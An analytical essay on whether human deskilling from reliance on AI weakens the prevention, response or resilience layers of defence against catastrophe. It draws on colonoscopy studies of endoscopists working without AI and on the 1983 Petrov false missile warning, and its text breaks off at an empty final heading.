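# Which layers of defence against catastrophe lost human competence weakens

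## The three layers and the claim about lost skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine does the task. Machines have taken over human skills for centuries, often with little harm, but artificial intelligence (AI) can take on a far wider range of work than a loom or a calculator, including work that protects people from disaster. One worry concerns disasters that could end the human species. People who rely on AI may go on preventing such disasters with its help, perhaps better than they could alone. But if one happens anyway and the AI is gone, they may no longer be able to contain the damage or survive it, because nobody has kept up the skills. On this view, lost skill leaves prevention largely intact and does most of its harm once prevention has failed.

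### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), asked why so many damaging events carry almost no risk of killing everybody. They answered that a threat has to get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Much of it is ordinary, because people give up activities that they notice are hurting them. A dangerous process must therefore either need very little human help or get past this tendency. Response stops a catastrophe already under way from becoming global. People who can see great harm tend to work together against it, so the harm keeps growing only if it hampers their cooperation or already has too much momentum. Resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. Some people live out of contact with everyone else for months at a time, some have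 several years of food stored, and even a small number of survivors might be able to rebuild.

The layers differ in when the work happens. Prevention happens entirely in advance. Response happens mostly under pressure, although the model's definition also includes preparations that limit the damage later. Resilience has to work after the damage, with whatever is left. The boundaries are not sharp, and one activity can serve several layers, but this difference in timing makes the claim about lost skill plausible at first sight. A laboratory screens for dangerous pathogens on a normal working day, with power and working software, while a town that has to feed itself after a global catastrophe may have neither.

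The model comes with a simple formula. Take one risk, say an engineered pandemic, and let p be the probability that it causes human extinction by some date, such as 2100. Then

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has occurred, and e is the probability that humanity dies out, given that the catastrophe has become global. The formula does not require the layers to be independent. Since g and e are conditional probabilities, each already describes the world as the earlier failure has left it. This matters for AI, because the size of e depends partly on whether any AI still works after a global catastrophe.

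If, to take invented numbers, c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves p to 0.05%. But taking four percentage points off c lowers p only to 0.06%, while taking four off e lowers it to 0.02%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative changes and to ask which term they could halve the most times. A term close to 100% is usually a poor candidate. A large asteroid strike becomes a global catastrophe almost at once, so g is near 100% and spending money to lower it would probably achieve little. Scanning the sky and securing food production are better uses of the money.

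The same arithmetic applies when a defence weakens. Doubling any term doubles p, so a loss of skill that raised e from 5% to 10% would do as much harm as one that doubled the chance of a catastrophe starting. A term already near 1 has little room to rise, so losing skill in a layer that was almost certain to fail adds almost nothing to p. In these terms, the claim is that deskilling multiplies g and e by more than it multiplies c. That could be true for some risks but not others, depending on how strong each layer was before the skills were lost.

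The model supports spending on defence in depth. Once the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out, the next sum of money does as much good in another layer, so a large budget should go to all three. This advice is weaker for a small budget, which may run out while a single layer still offers the best return.

One of the paper's examples is a nuclear war that starts from a false alarm. An early-warning system malfunctions, and a nuclear-armed state that believes it is under attack launches what is really a first strike. Smoke from the war darkens the sky and causes a nuclear winter in which humanity dies out. The catastrophe is an accident in origin, because a small number of people trigger it, they knew such a thing could happen, and nobody intended it. It grows through leverage, meaning that the damage reaches an enormous scale in one or a few steps. In its last phase it is a habitat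 risk, because it destroys the environment people need to live. Leverage leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step helps a great deal. The skills needed at different stages have little in common, since recognising a false alarm requires judgement within minutes, while surviving a nuclear winter requires growing or making food for years.

### Lost skill as a risk factor

The model treats deskilling as a risk factor, an event or lasting condition that doesn't cause extinction itself but makes one or more layers more likely to fail. For example, a regional war can be a risk factor even if it never spreads, because it damages the international cooperation that many defences depend on. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the term more broadly as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and the opposite as a security factor.

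Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the congestion prevented crews from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack harmed the passengers at Tenerife only because it removed a safeguard and a second misfortune also occurred.

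Risk factors can also build up slowly, without a conspicuous event. The paper's example is that steady growth in specialisation and global interdependence may weaken resilience. This is presumably because specialists rely on strangers for nearly everything outside their own work, which is a problem when those strangers are out of reach. Dependence on AI looks like a further step in the same direction, since the specialist people rely on is now a machine that itself needs electricity, chips and networks.

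Lost skill might also belong elsewhere in the model, among the capability risks. A capability risk permanently removes some ability that a society needs, so that the society dies out in the long run, perhaps after hundreds or thousands of years. The main example is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, so that a later disaster kills them. Another is a move to a form of society that cannot adapt to new circumstances. If a society could no longer look after itself without AI, and could not relearn how, that would come close to a capability risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that no clear line separates capability risks from events that merely damage a society's abilities. The claim about lost skill depends only on the weaker reading, that deskilling makes some other disaster worse.

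The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic help to contain the disease but might also slow research on a treatment that would stop it from being fatal. This omission is serious for deskilling because the same AI may serve all three layers, so that one failure weakens several defences at once, which engineers call a common cause failure. Better prevention could also erode the other layers, since people who rarely face emergencies get little practice in handling them. An AI system that lowered c while raising g and e might therefore raise or lower p, and nobody can tell which by studying prevention alone.

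The paper advises planners to make sure that a disaster cannot disable the response to it, so they should not store plans for a power outage on computers. This advice comes close to the worry about AI, because a society that keeps most of its know-how in AI systems has stored its skills in much the same way.

### Skill that fades and skill that never forms

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, distinguish deskilling from cognitive offloading, which means using an outside tool to reduce the load on working memory. Offloading is often harmless. An adult who already understands arithmetic loses little by using a calculator. Deskilling is the loss of skill that may follow when someone hands over a task for long enough. The skill shrinks gradually with disuse and seldom vanishes outright, which is why Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, likens skills to muscles.

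A skill can also be missing because nobody acquired it. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat this as a separate problem from losing a skill, though the broad sense of deskilling covers both. They report a trial in which almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants had to learn data-science tasks. Those with an AI assistant did better on the tasks, so their finished work would have made them look better trained. But they were worse at answering technical questions about the skills they had supposedly gained, worse at spotting the assistant's limits, and more confident in it.

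Skill loss depends on jobs as much as on tools. Krook cites Kunst, who examined wage and employment data from more than 160 countries and found that technological change since the 1950s had sharply reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. The skills declined because workers could no longer get the jobs in which people learn them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that once a task looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people in it and individuals have less reason to study it. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. The supply of skilled people can therefore start to shrink before any machine does the job well.

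The two kinds of loss affect response and resilience differently. Someone whose skill has faded may recover part of it with practice or a manual, but someone who never learned needs a teacher, and teachers become scarce as the last trained generation retires. An organisation can miss for years that its newer staff never learned, because its older staff would still cope in an emergency and its output looks as good as ever. The value of e depends in large part on how quickly survivors could recover lost skills.

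Deskilling is usually called enfeeblement when it spreads across a whole society and people come to depend on AI to run it. It is hard to say how far present societies have moved in that direction, partly because few AI researchers have looked. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with any kind of threat to users' cognition or mental health. The gap is striking, even though a keyword search will miss work that uses other terms, and medicine and aviation have their own literatures.

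Some writers doubt that deskilling is the right thing to fear. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the human mind, places the danger in unstructured delegation, where people hand judgement over to AI without working out what they should still do themselves. Writing, numeracy and computers all changed which skills people kept, and people don't miss most of the skills they lost. This seems right for everyday life, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe. Even well-planned delegation depends on the machine being available, and in a long blackout people may need a skill they never missed in ordinary times.

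### What people need in order to respond

"Skill" is a vague word for what a society loses. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* more precisely divides the capacity to respond to a threat into three parts. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what would help, implementation capacity is the ability to do it, and coordination capacity is the ability of a group to act together. A threat can damage any of these. Depression impairs reasoning by leading people to misjudge what help is available to them. A bombardment that destroys every semiconductor plant in a country removes implementation capacity. A pandemic can spread so much fear that people stop cooperating, even when each of them understands the danger.

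The essay is mainly about a feedback loop in which a threat reduces the capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and reduce that capacity further. Organised crime can take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police until there is little left to oppose it. The damage usually spreads beyond the original problem. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system, and the patient then dies of an infection that would otherwise have been minor. At some point the victim crosses a critical threshold and can no longer recover without outside help, typically well before the end, while it still has a fair amount of strength.

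Deskilling fits this picture in two ways. First, it creates its own loop, without any enemy, in which people rely on a tool, lose skill, and so have more reason to rely on the tool. Krook describes this loop in the workplace, where firms adopt a technology for efficiency and the resulting loss of skill deepens their reliance on it. Second, deskilled people enter any other crisis with less capacity, so a shock they would once have absorbed may push them past the threshold. This second effect matters more for the claim. Deskilling weakens people before the crisis, over years when nothing seems to be wrong, whereas in the essay's examples the threat weakens people as it advances, and alert people have some chance of noticing.

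It is easy to see how reliance on AI could wear down reasoning and implementation. The case that it could also weaken coordination is more speculative. In one version, from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people turn to AI for company, which weakens the social bonds they would rely on for mutual support in a crisis. *Disempowerment spirals* acknowledges that it has no tight argument for its wider thesis, that most routes to existential catastrophe would look something like a spiral.

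### Who comes near the claim

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give the best-known account of enfeeblement in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They expect people to become dependent on AI gradually, without a coup. Problems become faster and more complex, AI handles them better than people do, and people hand over more and more functions because it is convenient. Eventually, more AI may be the only workable way to deal with difficulties that AI has compounded. People then have little incentive to gain knowledge, lose their understanding of how civilisation works, and no longer have effective control. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to become so embedded in power grids and the internet that many people would refuse to accept the cost of keeping it easy to switch off. Their concern is the loss of control, and they do not consider how such a society would fare if the AI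 stopped.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* goes a little further in that direction. Its discussion of enfeeblement includes the possibility that society dismantles what it needs to function without AI so thoroughly that reversal becomes practically impossible, even if the danger is clear by then. This is very close to the second half of the claim, but the paper does not include the first half, that prevention would hold up better than the other layers.

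*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) addresses timing. Most writing on extinction from AI imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms erode society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, five kinds of harm have built up: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the resulting loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets and set off riots, existing distrust makes it harder to restore order, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot coordinate a global response.

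The scenario's structure closely matches the claim, with slow erosion followed by a trigger and then a failed response. However, deskilling is not among the five harms. In the scenario, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and Kasirzadeh counts the damage as unemployment and inequality. The scenario would be worse if the engineers who had to restart those grids had never done so without AI.

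Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. COVID-19 showed this when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence about the formula's g, since it shows how fast trouble can become global. It is much weaker evidence about e, because it did not test whether people could recover from losing the systems that keep them alive.

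Two further positions resemble the claim but differ from it on a crucial point. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them productive and content. If AI supplies the work, that reason weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence over the systems that govern their lives. They consider this an existential catastrophe even without an AI takeover. In the extreme case, people cannot meet even their basic needs because markets no longer maintain the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive.

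Krook's argument doesn't even involve a conflict of interest, because it assumes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do. People who insist on making their own choices therefore have to accept worse results. Humanity ends up like an adult under a court-appointed guardian. Krook counts this as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, which many readers will reject.

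In both accounts, the harm comes about because the machines keep working. The claim about lost skill concerns the opposite situation, in which people need the machines and cannot use them. It therefore needs neither Krook's premise about autonomy nor the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict. This also protects it from some of the criticism of such gradual scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gaps in these scenarios make their forecasts rather unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more narrowly that delegation and dependence do not by themselves amount to a permanent loss of human agency, and that anyone who thinks they do must explain why people could never restore it. The claim about lost skill requires only that people depend on AI when a disaster removes it. Restoration is still a problem for the claim, though,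 because people who can relearn a skill in weeks are in much less danger than people who need years.

None of these works contains the full claim. A forum post, *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy*, only raises the question of how lost skills affect a society's resilience when AI fails. The claim combines the layers from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the lost know-how from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the sudden trigger from Kasirzadeh, and adds a comparison between layers that none of them makes.

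That comparison also looks like the claim's weakest point. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes operators who have become passive supervisors and lost the awareness they need to detect anomalies, challenge the AI's output or step in when it fails. If prevention depends on someone noticing that the AI is wrong, lost skill weakens prevention too, even while the system is running and there has been no blackout or cyberattack. Prevention stays intact only while the AI is available and right, or while something other than the operator's skill catches its mistakes.

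We can test all this on a smaller scale against real events, asking the same three questions of each. The first is which layer people needed, that is, whether they were trying to stop a disaster from starting, keep it from spreading, or live through it. The second is whether the machine was available at that moment. A machine that runs but that nobody can trust counts as unavailable, as does one without power. The third is whether people could do without the machine, which depends on their unaided skill, or how well they do the task when the automation is absent.

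## Cancer screening with and without AI

Bowel cancer screening is prevention on a small scale, because a doctor finds and removes growths before they can turn into cancer. It is also a convenient place to look for lost skill, since hospitals already use AI to help find growths, they record what each doctor finds, and in some studies the AI is available one day and not the next.

In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. Endoscopists look mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can develop into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates get fewer bowel cancers later. The rate also depends on the patients, since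 men and older people have more adenomas.

During a colonoscopy, the AI analyses the camera's live video and marks anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the tube, judges what the AI has marked and removes any growths that need removing. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the AI and 36.7% without it. Results from everyday practice are less impressive, and Zhou's hospital dropped the system after a three-month trial showed no benefit.

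### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors perform without AI once they are used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that automatically switched it on or off according to the date. This let the researchers compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI on other days. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get familiar with the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

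The comparison covers 1,443 unaided colonoscopies, 795 before AI was introduced and 648 after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a very large one. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

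Doctors showed no clear decline in detecting the most dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These counts are small, so a real change could have been missed.

The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients on days with the AI on. This figure measures doctor and machine together, while the other two measure the doctor alone, so the three figures don't establish that the AI caused a decline and then reversed half of it. Comparing the 25.3% with the earlier 28.4% also mixes the effect of the AI with whatever else changed between the autumn and the winter. Comparing it with the 22.4% avoids that problem, because both figures come from the same months. But if working with AI had already made the doctors worse without it, 22.4% is too low a baseline, and the gap of 2.9 points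 overstates how much the AI helped. A gap that small between groups of this size could also be chance.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects earlier randomised trials, whose unaided doctors may also have been using AI on other patients. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking the design of each trial. If the suspicion is right, AI adds less to prevention than the pooled figures suggest.

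### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

The most serious rival explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival. The centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The unaided group in the second period included more men, which should have raised detection, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they entered age only as under or over 60, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible causes.

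The detection rate with the AI on gives this explanation some support. If the AI helps at all, and patients were as likely to have adenomas as before, the rate on AI days should have been above 28.4%. It was lower, although the difference was not statistically significant. Detection could have fallen both with and without the AI because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because the AI helped these doctors very little and their own searching had become worse.

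Part of the fall may also be a statistical effect. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. Groups that score unusually high in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, even if nobody's ability has changed. The detection rate of the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. A general loss of skill would more likely produce a similar decline in most doctors. However, detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

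Workload is another possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that a busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether they were hurrying. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead.

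This seems plausible, because skills practised for decades don't usually fade within a few months, especially when people still use them every other day. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to point something out. In another experiment, doctors detected less on breast X-rays when they expected computer support. Romańczyk, one of the study's lead authors, told Science in Poland that the team did not know whether doctors saw less without the AI or examined patients differently (*Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy*).

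Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more benign reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and give more attention to other skills, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The study did not measure these other skills, so it does not show whether the doctors had improved at them.

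The difference between lost skill and lower effort matters for catastrophes because people can correct a lapse in attention fairly quickly if they notice it, whereas a lost ability takes training to restore. But even people who have only become less attentive may not concentrate harder when they face a real emergency without AI. The Polish doctors could see whether the AI was marking their screens, so if habit explains their results, knowing that it was off did not bring their old habits back.

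### Larger studies from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. They installed AI in half of the examination rooms at a single Japanese centre and followed detection from January 2021 to December 2023. They matched patients examined with and without AI on their recorded characteristics, which left 4,712 for analysis. They tracked each group of doctors with a running tally of results, which shows whether performance is rising or falling. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed continued to improve in rooms without it. Those who had started below that rate showed no significant change in those rooms.

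Three years is a much better test of slow skill loss than three months, but doctors may also improve over that time for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show how much the doctors would have improved without it. It also excluded patients whom novices had examined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

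Henry and East raised a different worry in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, part of an exchange of letters in February 2026. They noticed that doctors in the Japanese study had found more of the larger adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. If so, the AI would weaken prevention even while it was working, and the standard measure would not show this because it counts a tiny adenoma as much as a large one.

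*Reply to Henry and East*, from Okumura's group, argues that the numbers are too small to support this interpretation, with 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to need AI to see one that size or to miss it because of AI. The reply therefore attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. That explanation is reasonable, but if the matching left the two groups unequal in how many had cancer, it may also have missed other differences, including changes in the patients over the three years. The reply also accepts that studies of deskilling have varied too much for definitive conclusions.

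The largest of the three studies is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more, rather than at least one adenoma. This measure requires no laboratory analysis, but doctors must judge size by eye.

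| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish study's central estimate very unlikely, at least for these doctors and this measure.

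There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors clearly benefited, but their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning in that time could have masked some loss. Three of these doctors contributed only 56 colonoscopies between them after the AI was removed.

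Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish study tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested them after AI had been taken away. Both results could be correct if the decline disappears as doctors get used to working alone again. The Polish team could not check for recovery because the groups of patients referred to the centres changed. On the evidence so far, a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists looks unlikely, but a temporary dip on days without AI is quite possible.

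None of this shows what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the beginning. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI helped such doctors while it was on. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research. An experiment with software engineers gives some reason for concern. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that they learned less from a task when they had an AI assistant.

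### What a dip in unaided skill costs

The harm from lost skill depends on how far doctors' unaided performance has fallen and how often they work without AI. Suppose the Polish estimate is right and AI does cause doctors to miss adenomas in six more patients out of every hundred on days without it. A clinic whose AI fails one day a year would then miss very few extra adenomas, while a clinic that uses AI every other day would miss many more. A clinic that only measures results with the AI on would not notice the decline, which is why van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately.

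Cancer screening gives some support to the idea that prevention can tolerate lost skill. Screening is planned work, so a clinic without its AI can often postpone routine appointments until the system is running again. Adenomas usually take years to become cancer, so a later examination may catch one that a doctor missed. This kind of prevention still depends on the AI being good, however, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in this field.

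Preventing a catastrophe may allow much less delay. A missed adenoma endangers one patient, and a health service can judge itself by its average over thousands, but a laboratory that lets a dangerous pathogen escape once may have no chance to do better. Endoscopists also see adenomas every week and learn from pathology results whether they were right, whereas people who guard against rare disasters may never face a real one in their careers. Their skill could decline a long way before any statistics showed it.

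The AI in these studies was also absent by plan, either under a trial schedule or because researchers removed it, and the cameras and the rest of the hospital kept working. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who commented for the Science Media Centre, was concerned about doctors who lose AI support suddenly, for example through a cyberattack. An attacker can choose the moment when people most need the system, and the same attack may disable the other tools they would fall back on. In that case, the number of days without AI in an ordinary year is a poor guide to the chance of losing it when it is most needed.

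## The false missile warning of 1983

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a false report of an American nuclear attack from a computer that seemed to be working perfectly. His problem was harder than that of the Polish endoscopists, who could see when their AI was off. The computer ran ordinary software rather than AI, but the case is useful for asking what people need to know before they can overrule an automated system.

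### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites watching for missile launches in the United States. The satellite system, Oko, had formally entered service only nine months earlier. The Soviet Union's ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left its leaders 15 minutes at most to decide what to do. The satellites might give them about 30 minutes, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol's *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning before it went to the main early-warning command centre.

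Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". Over the next few minutes the computer reported four more launches, changed the alert to "missile strike" and rated it at the highest level of reliability, as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Tensions were already high that month. On September 1 Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for later that autumn was cover for an invasion.

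Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. But they could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Radar operators had seen nothing either, but this was weaker evidence because radar would pick up missiles only well after launch. Petrov told headquarters that the alarm was false. By his own account, the odds that he was right were about even, and he felt relief only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

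In Podvig's reconstruction, the computer had probably sent the alarm up the whole chain of command to the General Staff before Petrov sent his assessment. In many popular accounts, Petrov instead kept the alarm from the Soviet leadership.

Sunlight probably caused the error. The Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would dim any light reflected from clouds or snow. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds apparently reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors, with little air in between to dim it. As more clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. Forden and colleagues inferred this from the geometry and call it a guess, but it fits the Soviet inquiry's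 reported finding that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields from a second angle with another satellite.

### An accident with little time for response

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a nuclear war of this kind as an accident that grows through leverage, and they note that leverage is most common in systems designed to concentrate power or control. Nuclear command is an extreme example. According to a 2004 interview with Petrov in the Sun Journal, Soviet leaders would have had about 12 minutes to wake up, get to their phones, take in the report and decide on a counterattack. If they had launched by mistake, American leaders would have had a similarly short time to decide how to respond to real missiles.

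This puts g, the chance that response fails in the first section's formula, close to 1 for a large mistaken launch, so lost skill could hardly raise it. Lost skill would do harm mainly by raising c, the chance that prevention fails, which contradicts the claim that lost skill leaves prevention largely intact. A small mistaken launch might be different, since Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion.

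The case also shows how hard it is to deal with a machine that is running but should not be trusted. In a blackout, people know that they have to manage without the machine, but Petrov first had to work out that the warning was worthless, and only people with some knowledge of their own can do that.

### Which knowledge did the work

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. A real first strike would involve hundreds, because the attacker would want to destroy the weapons that could hit back. Petrov had learned this in training, so an officer who had never questioned a warning could have known it too. The reason would also have failed if the reflections had produced hundreds of false launches instead of a handful, and Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles.

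Petrov also knew how the system worked. He was an engineer by training, had worked on the early-warning satellites and had written the emergency protocol. He knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. He also knew that a warning had to pass 28 or 29 separate checks, and he found it suspicious that this one had passed them all so cleanly. A less expert officer might well have found that reassuring. Someone who had only ever relayed the computer's warnings would be most likely to lack this kind of knowledge.

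The satellite picture and the radar also provided evidence, separate from the computer's verdict. The picture was useful only because someone in the bunker could interpret it and was willing to weigh it against that verdict. Petrov told the BBC that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readings, and that the radar operators were only a support service. An officer who followed the protocol exactly would have ignored the contrary evidence available to him.

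### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to act on a false warning even though other evidence contradicts it, as Petrov was at risk of doing.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, and some without. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it more often than not.

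The size of the effect may not carry over to officers, who have more training than students in a simulator and much more at stake. But the students knew how to read the gauges, and many of them still didn't look or didn't trust what they saw. Automation bias can therefore weaken prevention before people lose any skill. Deskilling makes the problem worse, because people who can no longer read the gauges can't use them to check the machine.

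Petrov believed that any other officer on shift would have passed the warning on as real. He told the BBC that he was the only one on the team with a civilian education and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. This is one man's opinion, given 30 years later, and another Soviet incident counts against it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one centre obeyed, and the officers at all the others recognised the order as an error. These officers were professional soldiers, although an unexpected alert order may be easier to doubt than a missile warning in a tense month.

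American officers also saw through false alarms. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape into the live warning computer, and screens at three command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers had checked the raw satellite data, consulted the radar stations and cancelled the alert. In June 1980 a faulty chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200. Officers again checked the raw data, although many already found the numbers implausible.

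These cases suggest that ordinary people can doubt a machine as long as they know how the equipment goes wrong and have another source to consult. That knowledge and the other source can both disappear if a machine takes over the interpretation as well as the detection.

An officer who doesn't know roughly how often a warning system gives false alarms cannot judge how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000 and that the satellites would certainly detect it. If they give a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If engineers reduce false alarms to 1 night in 100,000, that chance rises to about 50%.

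The better system also gives officers less practice in doubting it, and less reason to. It could still be safer overall. If there were a hundredth as many false alarms and officers became ten times as likely to pass each one on, they would still pass on only a tenth as many. Prevention can therefore survive much lost skill if errors really have become that rare. For AI in nuclear command, it would be hard to establish that they had. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that little data exists for training such systems or measuring their accuracy, and that a system which does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations.

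### Whether later checks would have stopped a launch

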